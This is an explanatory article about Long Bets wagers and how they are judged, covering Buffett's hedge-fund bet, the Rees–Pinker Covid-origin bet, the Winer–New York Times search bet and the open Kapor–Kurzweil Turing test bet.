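Buffett argued that people who hold the whole market earn the market's return, so everyone else, taken together, must earn the same return before costs. But active investors pay much higher costs. Loomis calculated that clients of a typical fund of hedge funds paid two layers of fees, totaling 2.5 percent of their money every year plus about 24 percent of any gains. The Vanguard shares that Buffett chose cost 0.07 percent a year.

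Protégé replied that the best hedge funds had beaten the market over full cycles, after fees and with less risk. Seides also thought US stocks were too expensive in 2007 to do well over the next decade. He later told an investing conference he had taken Buffett for "the patsy at the poker table," according to Advisor Perspectives' *Ted Seides Why I Lost My Bet with Buffett* (2017). Protégé put its chance of winning at 85 percent, and Buffett his at 60 percent.

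Protégé led after the first year because the index fund lost 37 percent in the crash of 2008, while the five funds lost 24 percent on average. Loomis (2013) reported in *Buffett pulls ahead in wager against hedge funds* that Buffett first took the lead in the fifth year, when the index fund was up 8.69 percent since the start and the five funds were up 0.13 percent. Seides conceded in May 2017, seven months before the bet was due to end.

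*Warren Buffett's 2017 Shareholder Letter* gives the final results. The index fund gained 125.8 percent, or 8.5 percent a year. The best of the five funds gained 87.7 percent, and the worst had gained 2.8 percent when it closed in 2017. The five funds gained about 36 percent on average, or roughly 3 percent a year. The foundation's announcement, *Warren Buffett Wins Million Dollar Long Bet*, gives returns of 7.1 and 2.2 percent a year for the whole decade, but these are the nine-year figures from Buffett's 2016 letter.

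### Were fees to blame?

Seides accepted the result but disputed Buffett's explanation. After seven years the funds trailed the index by 43.9 percentage points. In CFA Institute's *Betting with Buffett* (2015), Seides attributed 24.4 of those points to fees and the rest to market conditions. US stocks had done far better than foreign ones, which the hedge funds also held, and the funds had only about half of their money exposed to the market. Interest rates near zero had also reduced what the funds earned on cash and made it more expensive to bet against stocks.

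Buffett wrote that the stock market had not been unusual in those ten years, and that experts polled in 2007 would probably have forecast something close to 8.5 percent a year. In November 2017, Seides also called the index's return over the decade historically normal. He had mistakenly expected much less. Brad Case, a commenter on the 2015 article, pointed out that hedge funds had promised investors "the best and brightest," who then failed to foresee any of the conditions Seides blamed.

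The result is good evidence that two layers of fees are very hard to overcome. It is weaker evidence of how much the fees reduced returns, because the two sides held different investments with different levels of risk. By Seides's figures, the five funds roughly matched a global stock index over the first seven years, although he chose that comparison when he was already losing.

### From $636,500 to $2.2 million

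Each side put in $318,250 to buy US Treasury bonds that paid no interest but would be worth $1 million in total when the bet ended. The Long Now Foundation owned the bonds, according to Loomis. Branwen seems to be mistaken in writing that Buffett had not allowed the foundation to hold the money. The foundation gave up its half of the growth in return for a separate $20,000 gift from each side.

By Kaufman's test, Buffett should not have made the bet even on these terms. His $338,250 would have grown to about $665,000 in ten years at 7 percent. A 60 percent chance of sending $1 million to his charity was worth $600,000, and he would have needed to be about 67 percent sure to break even. These numbers support the programmer's view that Buffett was betting to make a point.

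Interest rates then fell, and by November 2012 the bonds were selling for 95.7 percent of their final value. Anyone who held them for the remaining five years would have earned only 0.88 percent a year. The two sides agreed to sell them and buy 11,200 shares in Berkshire Hathaway. Seides had wanted to put half of the money into Protégé's own fund, but the foundation did not meet the legal requirements for investors in that fund. Buffett promised to make up the difference if the shares were worth less than $1 million when the bet ended.

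The investments were worth $2,222,279, and all of it went to Buffett's choice, Girls Inc. of Omaha, a charity whose board included his daughter. If the foundation had taken its usual half of the growth on the same investments, it would have kept about $793,000, and the charity would have received about $1.43 million. Instead, the foundation got $40,000, but ten years earlier.

Buffett and Alexander Rose, then the foundation's executive director, presented the check on February 16, 2018. Girls Inc., which had an annual budget of $2.8 million, planned to use the money to turn an old convent into a home for girls who had grown too old for foster care. The home would be called Protégé House, after the side that lost the bet.

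## How bets are judged

When a bet reaches its end date, Long Bets accepts the bettors' answer if both are alive and agree on who won. Otherwise the Long Now Foundation decides. It did not have to rule on Warren Buffett's bet, because his opponents conceded.

Every bet has one winner. The foundation cannot split the money, although Stewart Brand suggested that option in 2001. The published rules do not allow for appeals or for calling off a bet whose result is unclear. The foundation promises to announce and discuss each outcome in public, which it calls "the whole point."

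The Long Now Foundation has been less strict with predictions that nobody challenged. Its *12 Long Bets and Predictions about 02020* (2020) answered "yes and no" to a claim that tickets for space travel, at least to the Moon, would be on sale over the counter by 2020. It also marked as true a prediction that renewable sources would supply 75 percent of new US electricity generation. The evidence was a government forecast from that January that wind and solar would make up 76 percent of new generating capacity. But the year was not over, and wind and solar plants generate far less than their full capacity. An opponent with money at stake would probably have raised both points.

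### Results that were easy to check

The first bet to be decided was over whether the US men's soccer team would win a World Cup before the Boston Red Sox won baseball's World Series. Mike Elliott bet on the soccer team and lost to Ted Danson in October 2004, when the Red Sox won. Elliott had expected immigration to improve American soccer and had argued that Boston's bad luck was beyond human help. Danson had replied that a World Cup team has the whole world against it. The Long Now Foundation reprinted a New York Times report in which Elliott said he was "sorta proud to be the first to have lost." Only one World Cup took place while the bet ran, far too few to test a theory about immigration.

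In 2013 the Long Now Foundation announced three more judgments, one of which took almost no work. Jason Galbraith had predicted in 2007 that neither major US party would hold primaries or conventions to choose its 2012 presidential candidate. Both parties held them as usual, and the foundation's *US Presidential election process largely unchanged in 02012* named the challenger, Sam Stigler, as the winner.

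Esther Dyson bet that by 2012 the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* would both have called Russia the world leader in software development, "or words to that effect." The Long Now Foundation found no such remarks and ruled for her opponent, Bill Campbell, although Dyson had sat on its founding board. It did not explain how it had searched ten years of the two newspapers, and it cited data on the size of India's technology industry, which had no bearing on what the newspapers had printed. The verdict is still very probably right, because Dyson had a strong incentive to produce an example if one existed.

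The bet on US driving was much closer. Daniel Simon, who expected oil to become scarce, predicted in 2005 that official statistics would show fewer highway vehicle miles in 2010 than in 2005. Glen Raphael bet $200 against him. Preliminary figures in early 2011 favored Raphael, showing 2.9996 trillion miles in 2010, about 0.3 percent more than the 2.9894 trillion in 2005. Big Gav (2011), in *The Long Bet on Peak Travel*, reported that Raphael had won, but the Long Now Foundation's *Long Bet on Peak Travel* had said that the figures needed to certify the bet were not yet out.

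The final count for 2010 was 2.9851 trillion miles, so Simon won. The Long Now Foundation gives 3.005 trillion for 2005, which is higher than the figure in the preliminary table, but the final 2010 count is below both. The foundation thought the recession explained the drop better than Simon's theory of scarce oil did, but it ruled on the numbers alone, as the terms required.

The physicist Michio Kaku took up John Horgan's challenge about a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics. The bet was easy to judge because anyone can look up the prize winners, whereas physicists may argue about string theory for decades. The Long Now Foundation declared Horgan the winner before the 2020 prize was announced, so it evidently took "by 2020" to mean before the year began. Horgan would have won under either reading, since the 2020 prize went to work on black holes.

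### Blogs against the New York Times

Dave Winer's bet with Martin Nisenholtz left the foundation with much more to decide. Winer had predicted that weblogs would rank higher than the *New York Times* site in Google searches on the top five news stories of 2007. The bettors had not said who would choose the stories, what counted as a weblog, or when anyone should run the searches. People also disagreed about who would judge the bet. In *Blogs vs. New York Times*, Rose (2007) quoted Paul Boutin, who said he had set up the bet and expected Google to name the winner. Winer said the decision belonged to the foundation alone.

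The foundation urged Winer and Nisenholtz to settle the bet themselves, but they asked it to decide. The Long Now Foundation's *Decision Blogs vs New York Times* explains how it handled the terms the bet had left undefined. The foundation used the Associated Press's list of top stories because Nisenholtz had suggested it and Winer had not proposed another. It counted anything that people would have recognized as a weblog in 2002, including commercial blogs, but for the *Times* it counted only pages on nytimes.com. Staff ran the searches several times and ignored pages dated after 2007.

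These were the search ranks, where 1 is the top result:

| Search | *Times* | Best blog | Best user-contributed page | Best commercial news page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech killings | 26 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Mortgage crisis | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Iraq war | 24 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Oil prices | 172 | 38 | 38 | 1 |
| Chinese exports | 57 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Blogs beat the *Times* in four of the five searches, so Winer won. His charity was the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web.

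Winer would also have won under other reasonable judging choices. The *Times* also owned the *International Herald Tribune*, whose site ranked ninth in a search where the best blog ranked tenth. This must have been the Virginia Tech search, so counting the *Tribune* would have cut Winer's margin to 3–2. The blogger Rogers Cadenhead had already reached 3–2 in a separate count. The foundation also tried two other lists of top stories and got similar results.

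Winer's larger argument was that people would turn from professional news to amateurs they trusted. The Long Now Foundation found that the winner on that question depended on the scoring method. User-contributed pages beat commercial news in three of the five searches, all because of Wikipedia, which was new in 2002 and which neither bettor had considered. But commercial news had the better average rank, 1.8 against 8.8 for user-contributed pages.

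The foundation thought the average answered the question more clearly. But that result depends entirely on the search for oil prices, where the best user-contributed page came 38th. Without that search, user-contributed pages win, with an average rank of 1.5 against 2.0 for commercial news.

### A woman on a men's team

Thomas Leavens, a Chicago lawyer, and Nils Gilman wrote tighter terms in 2008. Leavens predicted that a woman would join a team in one of five major US men's leagues by the end of 2020. She had to be on the regular-season roster, which ruled out preseason appearances like those of goaltender Manon Rhéaume in the National Hockey League in 1992 and 1993. Gilman argued that men's advantage in strength and speed was too large at the professional level. No team in the five leagues signed a woman, and Gilman won $500 for the history department at the University of California, Berkeley.

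The terms also covered "a person who identifies as a woman," so Leavens would have won if a transgender woman had made a roster. Gilman had not foreseen that possibility. The Long Now Foundation's *Nils Gilman Wins 12 Year Long Bet* reports that he had been thinking of athletes like Dennis Rodman, a male basketball player who once wore a wedding dress to promote his autobiography. The clause would still have settled a question that became far more contentious during the bet.

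### Rees, Pinker and the origin of Covid

Martin Rees and Steven Pinker had less luck with the terms of their bet. Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties. They all had to occur within six months, and that window had to open by the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The total stake was $400, so each man presumably put in the minimum of $200.

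Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and that regulations would work about as well as drug laws do. Pinker replied that people overestimate disasters they can easily imagine, and that very few people want senseless destruction. He also cited past incidents in which a cult sickened 751 people without killing anyone, the anthrax letters killed five, and a leak from a Soviet weapons program killed 66.

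The detailed terms mostly covered how to count casualties. The foundation would use the highest casualty figure from three health bodies, preferably one that included people who needed hospital treatment and left out indirect deaths. The terms did not explain how to establish the cause of an outbreak.

Covid easily passed the threshold. Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both men, counted at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. The bet therefore depended on where the virus came from. Rees would win if it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker would win if it had spread naturally from animals.

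In early 2020 the Long Now Foundation wrote that Rees's prediction had not come true so far. It rejected the theory that the virus was a bioterror attack on China but did not discuss a laboratory accident. By June 2021 the six-month window was nearly over. Rees (2021) returned to the bet in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, a New Statesman article with a headline about whether it was time to decide a winner.

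In *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, Pinker (2024) says that he and Rees agreed the early consensus for an animal origin of Covid was too weak to settle their bet, and that they eventually borrowed a test from the forecasting site Metaculus. According to Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that Covid more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Otherwise, Pinker would win.

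Neither man identifies the exact question, but Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) fits the description. Metaculus resolved it as "No," and its forecasters had put the chance at 1 percent. Pinker therefore won on the terms both men accepted. The foundation does not seem to have published a ruling or announced a payment. It doesn't need to rule when both bettors are alive and agree, but it promises to announce the outcome.

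### Did the right man win?

In December 2024, Ridley wrote that Covid was exactly what Rees had predicted, and he thought the wrong man was about to win. He pointed to a plan from the year before the outbreak, involving Wuhan scientists, to insert a feature called a furin cleavage site into a kind of bat virus. The virus that causes Covid belongs to the same group and has such a site. This evidence is circumstantial, since the plan does not show that anyone made this virus.

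Ridley's objection to the test is stronger than his case for a leak. He reviewed the 11 agencies and found that most had taken no position and had little reason to. China's agency would never have blamed a Chinese laboratory. The British government had replaced Public Health England in 2021, before the bettors adopted the list.

Pinker answered that a scientist should keep weighing all of the evidence, but a bet needs a fixed test and a deadline. He accepted that winning the bet "does not resolve the scientific question." He expected to win even though he thought the bet's original claim was more likely true than false. He had told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 percent, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted toward a leak.

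Pinker is right about what a bet needs, but the new test measured something different from the original bet. The 2017 bet was about whether a biological attack or accident would kill or injure a million people, while the 2022 agreement made the result depend on whether health agencies would publicly blame a laboratory, so every agency that stayed silent helped Pinker. Rees accepted this, so he was not cheated, but to readers of the record, Pinker's win looks like evidence that Rees's fear was exaggerated. The bettors could have avoided this problem by agreeing in 2017 who would win if the cause was still in dispute at the end.

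Waiting longer would not have given the bettors a clear answer, because a World Health Organization expert group finished more than three years of work in June 2025 without settling COVID-19's origin. According to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025), the group's chair said that most scientific data supported an animal origin, but that the group could not get the data it needed to evaluate a laboratory accident. Twenty-three of the group's 27 original members later repeated in Nature that most peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*. This evidence favors Pinker's side more than either bettor's own opinion did in 2024.

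The blogger Scott Alexander bet on the same question in a different way, wagering that two years of new evidence would not lead superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to favor a laboratory leak. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reports that their views hardly changed and that Alexander won $250,000. Unlike health agencies, people who answer a poll have to give an opinion, so this bet was sure to produce a result. But it measured forecasters' beliefs about the virus, which could be wrong.

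### The Turing test bet

For their $10,000-a-side bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil designed their own test in advance. Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, did not specify how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, filled in these details:

1. Kapor and Kurzweil each fill one seat on a three-person committee, and those two members choose the third. The Long Now Foundation appoints anyone the bettors cannot.
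2. The committee chooses three judges and three human participants whom the judges do not know.
3. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and the three humans for two hours each. This adds up to eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The computer and the humans may invent their life stories.
4. Each judge decides whether each of the four is a human or a machine, and ranks them from least to most human.

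To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three humans. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and Kapor wins otherwise.

The terms do not say how many trials the computer has to pass, though a session must include at least three, each with its own interviews and votes. If the judges cannot tell the computer from the humans and rank the four participants at random, the computer has at least a 50 percent chance of meeting the ranking standard in each trial, because at least two of the four will always meet it. If each judge labels only the lowest-ranked participant a machine, a computer that meets this standard will also have fooled two judges.

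If the computer had exactly a 50 percent chance of passing each trial, it would pass at least one of three trials 88 percent of the time, but all three only 12.5 percent of the time. The outcome of the bet for a perfect imitation of a human could therefore depend on how many trials it must pass, and nobody has written a rule for that. The committee can write one, preferably before anyone sees a result.

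Another clause, which has become harder to apply over time, requires judges and human participants whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, "whether used externally" or implanted. Read strictly, this could exclude anyone who uses a computer to think through a problem. The bettors can change a rule that proves unfair or impossible to carry out, and they will probably need to clarify this one.

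The Turing test bet was still open in 2026, and no official session appears to have taken place. In October 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave a computer an 85 percent chance of passing the bet's version of the test in time. A month later, on Manifold, where people trade on forecasts, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed 52 percent for much the same event. Traders may have doubted that anyone would hold the test. AI has improved a great deal since then, so both figures are out of date.

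Informal results do not count. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made news for passing a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and did not claim the bet, although a pass would have won it for him. He expected many dubious claims before a real one.

A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* quoted a later experiment with a much stronger result, in which people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the real human 73 percent of the time. They would have picked a model indistinguishable from a person about half the time. But the conversations lasted only five minutes, and the bet requires two hours with each judge. In two hours, a judge can return to earlier answers, look for contradictions in an invented life story, and try many more ways of exposing a machine. The committee also did not control the experiment, so even a two-hour version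 would not have ended the bet.

If Kurzweil wins, his argument will have been only partly right. In 2002 he expected engineers to reach human-level AI largely by scanning the brain and copying how it works. Today's chatbots instead learned mainly from text. Kapor had argued that learning from text could never be enough, because people learn most of what they know through experience and never write it down. The success of chatbots in short tests is evidence against his argument, though he was describing a test by a skilled judge with time to probe.

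Someone still has to organize the test. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge University AI center, notes that researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, so they are unlikely to run this one for their own purposes. Kurzweil or a committee member can call a session before the final one in 2029 by paying for it or raising the money, though the foundation can refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions. The final session would need at least 72 hours of interviews, and the terms do not name anyone to pay for it. If no computer has passed by the end of 2029, Kapor wins.
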